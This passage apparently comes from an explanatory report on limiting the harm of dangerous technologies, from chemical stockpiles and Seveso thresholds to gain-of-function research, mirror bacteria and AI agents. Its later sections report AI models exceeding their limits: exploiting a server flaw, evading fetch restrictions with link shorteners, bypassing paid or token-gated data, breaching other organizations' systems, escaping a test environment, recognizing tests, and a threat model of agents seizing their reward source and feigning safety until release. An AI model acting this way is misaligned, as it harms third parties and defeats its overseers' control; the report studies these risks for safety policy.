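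## Reducing the harm that one accident can do

When a company can't show how rarely its technology will have a serious accident, a regulator can still limit how much any one accident destroys. Such a limit doesn't depend on a failure rate that nobody can measure. For example, a tank holding 10 tonnes of chlorine can release at most 10 tonnes, however badly the company runs the plant.

### Leveson's reply to Perrow

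Nancy Leveson, the engineer who tested separately written programs with John Knight, thinks Perrow gave up on design too early. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy, the remedy he concentrated on, among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Engineers can instead replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove functions nobody needs, separate parts so that a fault in one doesn't reach the others, or shape connectors so that nobody can plug in the wrong one. Many of these changes also make the system simpler.

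Dulac and colleagues say that simpler, more loosely coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, with some loss of efficiency or features. How often that holds depends on the technology. Air traffic controllers can keep aircraft miles apart and lose only some capacity, but a reactor can't run without the fuel that makes it dangerous. Someone must then decide how much performance to give up for safety. Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called such questions "trans-scientific" because engineering alone can't answer them.

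### Finding dangerous commands

Engineers can use Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards to design out. They look for commands that would be dangerous even if every part worked as specified. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999, is a likely example. When its landing legs unfolded, their sensors probably sent a brief false signal. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut the engines down about 40 meters above the ground, even though the legs and the software were both working as their designers intended.

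An STPA of the landing would have four steps:

1. The analysts name the loss and the hazard. Here the loss is the spacecraft, and the hazard is hitting the ground too fast.
2. They draw a diagram of what controls what, and of the information each controller receives. The software controls the engines and learns about touchdown from the leg sensors.
3. They take each command and ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early or too late, or to keep it up for the wrong length of time. "Shut down the engines" is dangerous while the lander is still in the air.
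4. They ask how the controller could come to give the command at that moment. One answer is a false touchdown signal, so the designers make the software erase any signal it received before the lander was close to the ground.

The example is easy because the answer is already known. Analysts can examine only the commands and information on their diagram, and the last step depends on what they can imagine. Dulac and colleagues concede that engineers usually can't predict every accident in a complex system, though they think a thorough analysis can prevent whole classes of them. STPA also doesn't produce a probability, so it can't bound the risk.

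The third step is still useful when nobody understands the controller. If an AI agent has permission to delete a company's customer records, the analysts can see that this command is dangerous without knowing why the agent would give it. They can then remove the permission or make deletions reversible for a month.

### Inherently safer design

Chemical engineers had reached similar conclusions by the 1970s. In June 1974 an explosion at a plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, responded in 1977 with a lecture called "What you don't have, can't leak". He argued for what engineers now call inherently safer design, which means removing or shrinking a hazard instead of adding safeguards against it. They usually divide it into four strategies:

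- **Minimize:** keep less of the dangerous substance on site.
- **Substitute:** use something less dangerous. After the attacks of September 2001, the Blue Plains sewage plant in Washington, DC, replaced the chlorine gas it had received in 90-ton rail cars with a liquid related to household bleach.
- **Moderate:** use the substance in a less dangerous form, for example diluted or at a lower pressure.
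- **Simplify:** remove equipment and steps that give people chances to make mistakes.

The first strategy could have reduced the harm from the gas leak at Bhopal. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 41 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a very toxic liquid, and most of it boiled off and spread over the city while people slept. The plant had safeguards, but its operators had turned off the tank's cooling and disconnected the flare that should have burned escaping gas, and the gas overwhelmed the scrubber meant to neutralize it. People still dispute how the water got in. Union Carbide, the plant's majority owner, blamed sabotage.

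A smaller stock of methyl isocyanate would have limited the harm, whichever account is right. The plant made it as an intermediate step toward a pesticide and stored it until needed. Kletz pointed out that a plant could use the chemical as fast as it made it, with only a small amount in the pipes at any time. A plant could also combine the same raw materials in a different order and never produce methyl isocyanate, although it would still have to handle phosgene, another poisonous gas.

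Not all companies drew this lesson. In August 2008 an explosion at a Bayer plant in Institute, West Virginia, killed two workers and threw debris around a tank that held about six tonnes of methyl isocyanate. The tank survived, and the next year Bayer announced that it would cut its stock of the chemical by 80 percent.

Each strategy can also create a new danger. Refrigerator makers replaced toxic ammonia with chlorofluorocarbons, which are safe to breathe, but decades later scientists found that these were destroying the ozone layer. A regulator who demands a substitute should therefore also ask for a hazard analysis of the substitute.

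### Duties triggered by quantity

The European Union regulates stored quantities of dangerous substances under rules named after Seveso, an Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud containing dioxin in July 1976. The current version, Directive 2012/18/EU, sets two thresholds for the total quantity of each substance at a site.

| Substance | Lower threshold (tonnes) | Upper threshold (tonnes) |
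|---|---|---|
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 50 | 200 |
| Liquefied petroleum gas | 50 | 200 |
| Gasoline and similar fuels | 2,500 | 25,000 |

A company that reaches the lower threshold has to notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. At the upper threshold it also has to submit a safety report, prepare an emergency plan and tell the neighbors what to do in an accident. The upper threshold for methyl isocyanate is 0.15 tonnes, and the tank at Bhopal held more than 250 times as much.

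A company can't escape these duties just by keeping each substance below its threshold. For substances with the same kind of hazard, it must divide each quantity by that substance's threshold and add up the results. The rules apply if the total is 1 or more. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 0.15 tonnes of phosgene is below both lower thresholds, but its total is 6/10 + 0.15/0.3 = 1.1, so the rules apply.

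An inspector can check a quantity in an afternoon, whereas checking a claimed accident rate may take centuries of operation. But the thresholds only trigger duties, and a company that meets those duties may keep as much chlorine as it can justify in its safety report. The directive also doesn't cover transport outside the site, so a company could get below a threshold by keeping less chlorine in its tanks and more in transit.

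### What halving a stock achieves

Suppose a chemical plant stores 40 tonnes of a toxic gas in one tank, and each delivery fills the tank. The tank empties by accident about once in 10,000 years, and half of these releases happen during deliveries. A full release would kill 2,000 people, and the number of deaths is proportional to the amount released.

| Arrangement | Tank releases per 10,000 years | Deaths in the worst accident | Average deaths per year |
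|---|---|---|---|
| One 40-tonne tank | 1 | 2,000 | 0.20 |
| One 20-tonne tank, plant uses half as much gas | 1 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| One 20-tonne tank, twice as many deliveries | 1.5 | 1,000 | 0.15 |
| Two 20-tonne tanks side by side | 2 | 2,000, if one cause empties both | 0.20 |
| Two 20-tonne tanks in different towns | 2 | 1,000 | 0.20 |

Halving the stock halves the worst-case harm, but the extra deliveries cancel half of the reduction in average harm. Splitting the stock between two adjacent tanks reduces neither the worst-case nor the average harm unless something reliably prevents one accident from emptying both.

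The worst-case column is much easier to defend than the average. If releases turn out to be 100 times as frequent as the company estimated, all the averages rise a hundredfold, but the worst accident from a single 20-tonne tank still kills 1,000 people. That number depends on assumptions about the wind and how many people live nearby. If a smaller cloud doesn't reach the nearest houses, halving the stock reduces the harm by more than the table suggests.

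With explosives, by contrast, the distance a blast reaches grows with the cube root of the quantity, so the area it damages grows with the quantity to the power of two-thirds. Halving the stock reduces that area by only 37 percent. If a company moves half of its explosives to a second town of equal density, and each store is as likely to explode as the original was, the worst accident kills 37 percent fewer people, but the average number of deaths per year rises by 26 percent.

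### Distance and dispersal

Regulators can also reduce the harm by keeping people away. In 1950 an advisory committee to the US Atomic Energy Commission proposed a simple rule for how much empty land a reactor needed around it:

radius in miles = 0.01 × √(heat output in kilowatts).

A large modern reactor produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, so by this rule nobody should live within 17 miles of it, an area of more than 900 square miles. The industry wanted to build closer to its customers, and regulators came to accept strong containment buildings in place of distance. Today the area that an American plant's owner must control often extends less than a mile from the reactor, and further rules limit how close the nearest town may be.

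This replaced a limit on harm with a safeguard that has to work. Containment worked at Three Mile Island but failed at Fukushima, where the authorities evacuated everyone within 12 miles and some communities beyond. The 1950 rule would have given a radius of about 15 miles for the two larger reactors that melted down there.

Perrow came to favor a similar approach for other hazards. In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), he argued that the United States should shrink its targets, whether the threat was an accident, a storm or a terrorist attack. He wanted smaller stocks of toxic and explosive materials, fewer people living on flood plains, and less of the country's critical infrastructure controlled by a few large companies.

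As the explosives example shows, dispersal creates more sites to guard, inspect and staff, and a country may have more accidents in total even though none is as bad as before. That trade is sensible when the largest accident would be intolerable, but poor when even the largest would be modest, because then the total matters more.

### The case for recovery

All these measures require somebody to know what the hazard is. Dulac and colleagues observe that a shipbuilder needn't predict every way a ship could sink to know that it needs lifeboats. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky built a general argument on this idea in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with a danger after it appears and to learn from it.

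Wildavsky thought governments relied too heavily on anticipation, because most dangers that people fear never arrive and many of the harms that do occur are a surprise. Each preventive measure uses money and attention, and some cause harm themselves, as he and Nichols had found at American reactors. General resources such as wealth, knowledge and spare capacity help against dangers that nobody has predicted. He accepted anticipation where people know what is coming and what to do about it.

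Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that policy can't rely mainly on prevention, because AI's risks are too hard to determine before people use it. They favor four groups of measures. The first strengthens society generally, for example by protecting the free press. The second makes good policy easier to develop, through steps such as adding technical expertise in government. The third would help however AI develops, and includes early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and help for software developers who use AI to find flaws before attackers do. The fourth promotes competition, open releases of models and a variety of regulators.

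Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the fourth group might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would still pursue it, but cautiously, and be ready to change course. Changing course is hard with open releases, because a developer can't recall copies of a model it has published. The first three groups are much easier to support, since people who disagree about the future of AI could agree on all of them.

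By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) had become more emphatic. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and say it must become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on making every model behave safely or on keeping models from people who would misuse them.

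Resilience is harder to inspect than a tank of chlorine, whose contents can be measured in tonnes. But a regulator can test it in one organization at a time. For example, the regulator could require a hospital that uses AI agents to show in a drill that it can switch them off, treat patients for a week without them and restore its records from a copy the agents can't reach.

### Accidents that nobody recovers from

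Resilience offers no protection against an accident that a society can't recover from. If such an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the chance over a century is about 9.5 percent, however quickly the society rebuilds after lesser disasters. The society can't learn from the accident either, so the argument for trial and error doesn't apply.

Preparation can move some accidents out of this category. A country that can produce a vaccine within weeks could survive an outbreak that would otherwise overwhelm it. But an AI agent might interfere with the recovery. Criminals who lock up a company's data for ransom often destroy the backups first, and a capable agent pursuing a harmful goal would have the same reason to destroy them.

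Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that AI will reach that point. They distinguish capability, which is what a system could do, from power, which is its ability to change the world. They expect capabilities to keep growing but think people can stop even very capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe. People who fear superintelligence doubt this, so they focus on giving powerful systems the right goals. A regulator who is unsure which side is right should build resilience against accidents that leave survivors and look for other protection against those that don't.

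### Disconnecting agents from the internet

AI companies have begun to limit what their agents can reach. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described four kinds of behavior. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

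Anthropic nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring measures, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that Anthropic thought clearer instructions about targets and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures, but recognized that real users give ambiguous instructions every day.

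In Perrow's terms, this is decoupling. An agent with no connection to a police website can't send it a form, whatever the agent has misunderstood. But a test on a copy of the web is less realistic, so a model can recognize it more easily and the results are weaker evidence of how the model behaves on the real web. The restriction also applies only to internal evaluations, and many of the agents that customers use need the web to work.

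A company also has to verify that the connection is gone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in configuring the tests had left the connection live. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the company didn't find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

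Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports more configuration errors that models had made use of, though none led to a breach outside the test environment. The company has added a classifier, a program that blocks an apparent escape attempt before it runs and alerts a person. Like any safeguard, the classifier can fail. A computer with no network hardware would come closer to Kletz's empty tank.

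### Whether a model can have a smaller inventory

A chemical company can limit the harm from an accident by storing half as much chlorine, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no obvious equivalent. Every copy of the model has all its skills, and making another costs almost nothing. Running half as many copies reduces the number of mistakes, but not the harm that the worst one can do.

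The closest equivalent is the money, records and equipment that the model's agents can reach. Suppose the illustrative service, which completes 100 million tasks a day, lets an agent spend up to $10 on each task. All the agents share one model, so a single flaw could make them spend $1 billion in a day. A cap of $1 million a day on the whole service would reduce that maximum a thousandfold. The company should therefore set combined limits for everything that could fail together, as the Seveso rules do when they add up the substances on a site.

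Unlike chlorine in a tank, an agent can try to get around its limits by looking for passwords, accounts or computers that nobody gave it. Two of the four behaviors in Anthropic's October report were ways around a limit on access. A limit holds only if something the agent can't influence enforces it, such as a bank that refuses payments above a cap. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against giving models more data and resources to improve their decisions about safety, because this increases the power that people would have to control.

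Limiting a model's access to money and networks doesn't prevent harm from its answers. A single explanation of how to make a dangerous virus may be enough. A developer could try to remove knowledge of viruses from the model, which comes closest to removing the hazard. Narayanan and Kapoor generally oppose such measures because they think controlling the model draws attention away from defenses closer to the harm, such as restricting dangerous materials and equipment. Those defenses also work against people who learned from a textbook. But they have to stop every attempt, while a model without the knowledge can't help with any of them.

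## Deciding whether to limit use, limit capability or not build

A developer that removes knowledge of viruses from a model gives up some capability in order to rule out one kind of harm. A regulator can require a whole industry to make a similar trade. It can set a deployment limit, which restricts how much, where or by whom a technology may be used, or a capability limit, which restricts how powerful a system anyone may build, whatever its safeguards. It can also ban the technology.

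### Perrow's three groups

Perrow ended *Normal Accidents* by sorting technologies on two scales, catastrophic potential and the cost of alternatives. In judging catastrophic potential, he left out deaths among operators, counted passengers only when more than about 100 could die at once, and worried most about bystanders and future generations, who had not agreed to the risk. The cost of alternatives was how much society would lose by doing without the technology or getting the same benefit another way. He admitted that his ratings were impressionistic.

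| Group | Technologies | Perrow's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | Nuclear weapons, nuclear power | The risks outweigh any reasonable benefit |
| Restrict | Some marine transport, genetic engineering | Society needs them or expects a lot from them, but runs more risk than it has to |
| Tolerate and improve | Chemical plants, airlines, air traffic control, mining, fossil-fuel power plants, cars | Modest effort would make them safer |

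He argued against nuclear power partly because there was so little operating experience with it. Ohio University's *Book Review* gives his figures. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident, there had been about 500 reactor-years of operation, fewer than 35 of them from reactors as large as the one in the accident. By the rule of three, even 35 reactor-years without an accident could not rule out an average of one accident every 12 reactor-years.

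Several of these placements now look wrong. Perrow expected accidents at chemical plants to kill hundreds of bystanders at most, but the Bhopal leak killed thousands in the year the book appeared. He complained that airlines had failed to improve their safety record, which then improved greatly. He also wrote that safe coal-fired plants were an alternative to reactors and had no catastrophic potential. He was right about accidents, but he did not count ordinary pollution, and coal smoke kills people every day.

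Another weakness of Perrow's chart is that it gives a whole industry one position, while a regulator usually has to decide about a particular kind of project. Perrow rated genetic engineering alongside nuclear weapons for catastrophic potential. Four decades of using it to make insulin and vaccines have produced no catastrophe, but a few experiments in the same field could still cause one.

### Expected deaths from one laboratory

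In 2012 two teams published experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The teams wanted to learn which mutations might make it spread more easily, so that health agencies could watch for them. This was gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new abilities.

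The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby tried to put a number on the danger. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied four inputs:

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental infections per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that one infection spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% |
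| Share of 7 billion people infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% | 60% |
| Published estimate of expected deaths per laboratory-year | 2,000 | 1.4 million |

The infection rate came from four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years at American laboratories at the second-highest biosafety level. The expected deaths are an average over many years, nearly all of which would have no deaths. The article's low estimate of deaths in a pandemic, an intermediate figure of 2 million, appears to be wrong. Its inputs give about 17 million, and only that figure leads to 2,000 expected deaths.

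Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative. They said it might be too high, because laboratories doing this work usually take extra precautions and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. It might also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, since nobody had published separate figures, and because some countries have weaker standards than the United States.

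### Fouchier's reply

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same American records in January 2015 and reduced the risk step by step to fit his own laboratory, where ten people had access. An infection that spread to others would happen there far less than once in 33 billion years, he concluded. At the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, it would happen about once in 830 laboratory-years. The two figures differ by a factor of about 40 million:

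| Fouchier's adjustment | Risk falls by a factor of about |
|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus, and only ten people have access | 14 |
| Airtight cabinets, protective clothing, training and work in pairs | 10 |
| Workers are vaccinated against the virus | 3 |
| Workers take an antiviral drug after any exposure | 5 |
| A vaccinated, treated worker gives off less virus | 100 |
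| Quarantine cuts the worker's contacts from about 100 to one or none | 100 |
| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well among people | 2 |

Three round numbers that Fouchier chose, 10, 100 and 100, together account for a factor of 100,000. He acknowledged that nobody knew exactly how well each safety measure worked, but considered his choices conservative. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called the 10 and the 100 for quarantine arbitrary. They thought clinical data supported at most a 5- to 8-fold reduction in the virus that a treated worker gives off. They also applied the rule of three to the record of zero virus infections in 2,044 laboratory-years and got an upper limit of 0.15 percent a year, only slightly lower than the 0.2 percent they had used.

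Their most damaging objection was that nearly every safeguard factor applies only if the accident happens inside the protected laboratory and somebody notices it. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff sent other laboratories samples containing anthrax, Ebola virus or H5N1, or material they believed contained these pathogens only in harmless form. The people at risk worked in those other laboratories, without the same protection.

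Suppose only one infection in 1,000 happens outside the protected laboratory. At the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range of estimates, these infections alone would start a pandemic about once in 830,000 laboratory-years. That is rare, but 40,000 times as frequent as Fouchier calculated. Better cabinets in his Rotterdam laboratory would not reduce the risk from infections that happen elsewhere.

### From how to do the work to whether to do it

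The exchange produced no agreed number that a regulator could use, and it showed that better laboratory practice could not supply one. The debate therefore turned to whether the experiments were worth doing. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, had already appealed to the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of research ethics. They read it as allowing experiments that endanger human life only if the benefits are large enough and no safer method can provide them.

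Lipsitch and Inglesby added that the right comparison is with what else the same money and staff could do, such as developing vaccines or studying flu viruses without making them more dangerous. Unexpected discoveries are a good reason to do science, but those projects might produce them too.

Fouchier's defense that ferret results would not carry over to people also weakened the case for the benefits, because the less the results carry over, the less they help to spot dangerous viruses in the wild. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave an example in which one in four ferret-adapted strains is dangerous to people. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate, which is still very high, but a health agency that relied on the mutations would be responding to a harmless strain three times out of four. The virus that caused the 2009 flu pandemic, which killed more than 100,000 people, lacked a mutation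 that experts had treated as a warning sign.

Supporters could point out that the CDC did use such mutations to decide where to send investigators, and that a century of influenza research had produced no recorded release from a laboratory. Fouchier also noted that flu pandemics arise naturally about every 30 years, a far higher rate than he thought plausible for a laboratory. That comparison depends on how many laboratories do the work. Doubling the natural rate would take about 30 laboratories at the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's risk range and more than 300 at the bottom.

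On balance, the critics had the better argument about these experiments. Their risk estimate may well be too high by a factor of 100 or more, but the benefits were uncertain and mostly available by other means, so even a modest risk would make the work a poor choice.

### American policy since 2014

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It identified 18 projects that might qualify. The pause did not cover disease surveillance or vaccine development. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, then hired a firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks.

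Gryphon estimated a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance each year that an accident in this American research would start a pandemic, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. The article doubled that range to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover research in other countries, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year. Over a century, the chance of at least one such pandemic would be 1.6 to 55 percent. Although based on a professional assessment, this range is too wide to show whether the risk was small or intolerable. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), who carried out the assessment for Gryphon, later called in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* for more research on laboratory accidents.

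The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and had a panel review the riskiest proposals one by one. A broader oversight policy followed in 2024, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend research that might be dangerous and to write a stricter one. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared on 20 July 2026. It bars federal money for work that has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work could also seriously harm society:

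- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that has died out

This is a capability limit because it depends on what the microbe could do, regardless of how good the laboratory is. Researchers first assess their own proposals. An independent board reviews those that might produce one of the outcomes and may audit up to a quarter of the rest each year. Researchers and institutions that fail to report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

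The policy has large gaps. It does not stop privately funded experiments, and the government says that stopping them would require a new law. It also generally allows researchers to design new biological agents on a computer, as long as they do not then make a prohibited one.

Scientists have criticized the policy as both too loose and too strict. Lipsitch, who said in 2015 that the riskiest work "should be stopped altogether" (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *dangerous pathogen research should be stopped for good*), now thinks the new rules could prove to be either, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half of the 40 projects suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an officer of the American Society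 for Microbiology said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research used to detect and treat disease.

The tuberculosis projects suggest that the limit covers some work with little catastrophic potential. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to publish detailed guidance, and the suspensions continue until they do. Rules on laboratory practice remain in place, and NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending its biosafety rules to all biohazards, which would cover the great majority of experiments that no ban affects.

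### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Immune systems, viruses and predators identify other organisms partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or attack it. It could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with little to stop it.

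In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had once worked toward mirror life themselves, described this danger in the journal *Science* and in a long technical report. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes the *Science* article as a call for a moratorium and a public discussion. The scientists believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that the technology is perhaps 10 to 30 years away.

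Since then the warning has gained support, though little of it is binding. A UNESCO committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells, and two foundations, Sloan and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they will not fund work aimed at mirror organisms, as ECOticias reports. The American policy of July 2026 added a ban on federal funding for creating mirror organisms, which a footnote counts as making an agent more harmful. No government had outlawed the research by September 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders as steps toward regulation.

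It is hard to decide where restrictions should begin. Individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and they could make longer-lasting medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. But a laboratory that learned to make them in bulk might develop tools that would also help to build a mirror cell. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that prevention is proving harder than the wide agreement would suggest.

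Even so, mirror bacteria are about as strong a case for not building something as a regulator will meet. The worst accident could be beyond recovery, and nobody could test whether the bacteria would spread unless someone made them first. Stopping would also sacrifice little, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living cell, and no company, patient or army yet depends on the bacteria.

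### The price of Germany's nuclear exit

Ending the use of a technology is much harder when people already depend on it. Germany had 17 power reactors when the Fukushima accident happened in March 2011. It shut eight of them that year and the last three in April 2023.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records to model how each power plant would have run between 2011 and 2017 if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports supplied most of the replacement electricity, and the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They estimated the total cost of the phase-out at about $12 billion a year, mostly from those deaths. The 2022 journal version lowered this to between 3 and 8 billion euros but reached the same conclusion.

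The accident record allows a rough comparison. At one core melt per 4,000 reactor-years, the eight reactors closed in 2011 would have had one about every 500 years. That accident would have had to kill 550,000 people to match 500 years of deaths from the pollution. High estimates of the eventual toll from Chernobyl are around 60,000. Closing the reactors would therefore have caused more deaths than it prevented even if the pollution killed only a quarter as many people as the economists estimated.

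The main objection is that the model takes the growth of wind and solar power as given. Supporters of the nuclear exit see the exit and that growth as one political bargain. They argue that if reactors had stayed open, Germany might have built less renewable power, and the saving in coal would have been smaller than the model estimates. Deaths from pollution are also a statistical estimate, and a count of deaths leaves out the land and homes that people lose after a meltdown. These are reasons to doubt the exact figure, and the bargain may have been real, but a government that was free to choose the order could have closed its coal plants first.

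Perrow's second scale has to include this kind of harm. Before limiting a technology, a regulator should ask what people will use instead, how many people the substitute will hurt, and whether the limit can wait until a better substitute is ready.

### Agents that no test can clear

In April 2024 Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* that developers should not be permitted to build one kind of AI at all. They were concerned with long-term planning agents, which choose their actions by how well they expect them to serve a goal over a long period. Their argument, with its steps spelled out, runs as follows:

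1. Developers often train agents by rewarding success, so a capable agent may learn to plan for as much reward as possible.
2. Such an agent could get more by taking control of whatever supplies the reward, and could keep it by preventing people from interfering.
3. A test that gives the agent a real chance to do this is dangerous, because the agent might succeed.
4. A test that gives it no real chance is safe, but a capable agent may recognize the test and behave well until it is released.
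5. Passing the tests therefore does not show that the agent is safe, so developers should not build agents that are capable enough for this to matter.

Evidence since 2024 has strengthened the fourth step. OpenAI reported that one of its newer models showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than its predecessor did.

The second step is more open to dispute. Training an agent with rewards does not guarantee that it will pursue reward as its goal, just as a person who learned to cook for praise may come to care about the food. The agent might end up with a harmless goal, or with no consistent long-term goal. These possibilities make the danger uncertain but do not rule it out, so a regulator who wants an upper limit on the risk would still need evidence about what goal, if any, the agent has.

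The conclusion also holds only if researchers have no evidence about an agent's goals beyond its behavior. Reading those goals reliably from the agent's internal workings would provide such evidence, but no developer has yet done this well enough to support a risk bound. Cohen and colleagues also do not specify when an agent becomes "sufficiently capable". Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so a regulator would have to decide which existing products to cover. Mirror bacteria do not raise this problem because nobody has made them.

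### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. Early signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

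The statement puts the burden of proof on the developer, as NASA's original launch rule did, but it doesn't define what would count as proof. Scientists could agree that a system was safe without specifying which accident they meant, how likely it was or over how much use. Nobody can measure superintelligence before it exists, so a law would also need a proxy that inspectors can check, such as the computing power used in training.

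The next month, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, proposed an international agreement to set such a limit and restrict research that would make the limit easier to evade.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. This happened during OpenAI's own evaluations, so a limit on deployment would not have prevented it. The models were not superintelligent and the incident was not a catastrophe, but someone who thinks a future model could do irreversible harm in the same way has a reason to limit what companies build as well as what they release.

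### The case against capability limits

Opponents of restrictions point to the benefits people would lose. Waymo's robotaxis have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Requiring proof of safety before allowing them on the road would have given up that benefit and prevented the driving that supplied the proof. More general AI could do much more good, for example by speeding up the search for medicines.

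Suppose that more capable AI would save a million lives a year, and that a catastrophe would kill a billion people. Counting only lives, delaying the AI by a year would be worth it if the delay lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. The delay has to make the catastrophe less likely, not just postpone it, so it helps only if people use the year to learn how to make the technology safer.

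A limit may also fail because rivals carry on. If one company stops and all its customers move to an equally careful rival, the expected number of accidents stays the same. If the rival has twice the accident rate, the expected number of accidents from those customers doubles. Germany faced a mild version of this problem when it replaced some of its nuclear power with imported electricity, since its neighbor France gets most of its electricity from reactors.

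Perrow considered a race of this kind in 1984, when American investors warned that strict rules would let Japan win the market for genetic engineering. He answered that the public would get the same products whichever country sold them, so only the investors would lose. This is a good answer for insulin but a poor one for a weapon, or for an AI system that gives its owner a lasting military advantage. It also fails if the rival's accident would harm everyone, though the rival then has its own reason to agree to a limit. The risk of losing to a rival is therefore a stronger argument against one country limiting itself alone than against a shared agreement.

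Limits can also concentrate power. If only licensed companies or governments may build the strongest models, everyone else has to trust them, and an exemption for military work would leave the most dangerous uses outside the limit. A ban that covered everyone would avoid this, but someone would need the authority to inspect laboratories and data centers around the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse by increasing the familiar harms of technology under capitalism, such as inequality.

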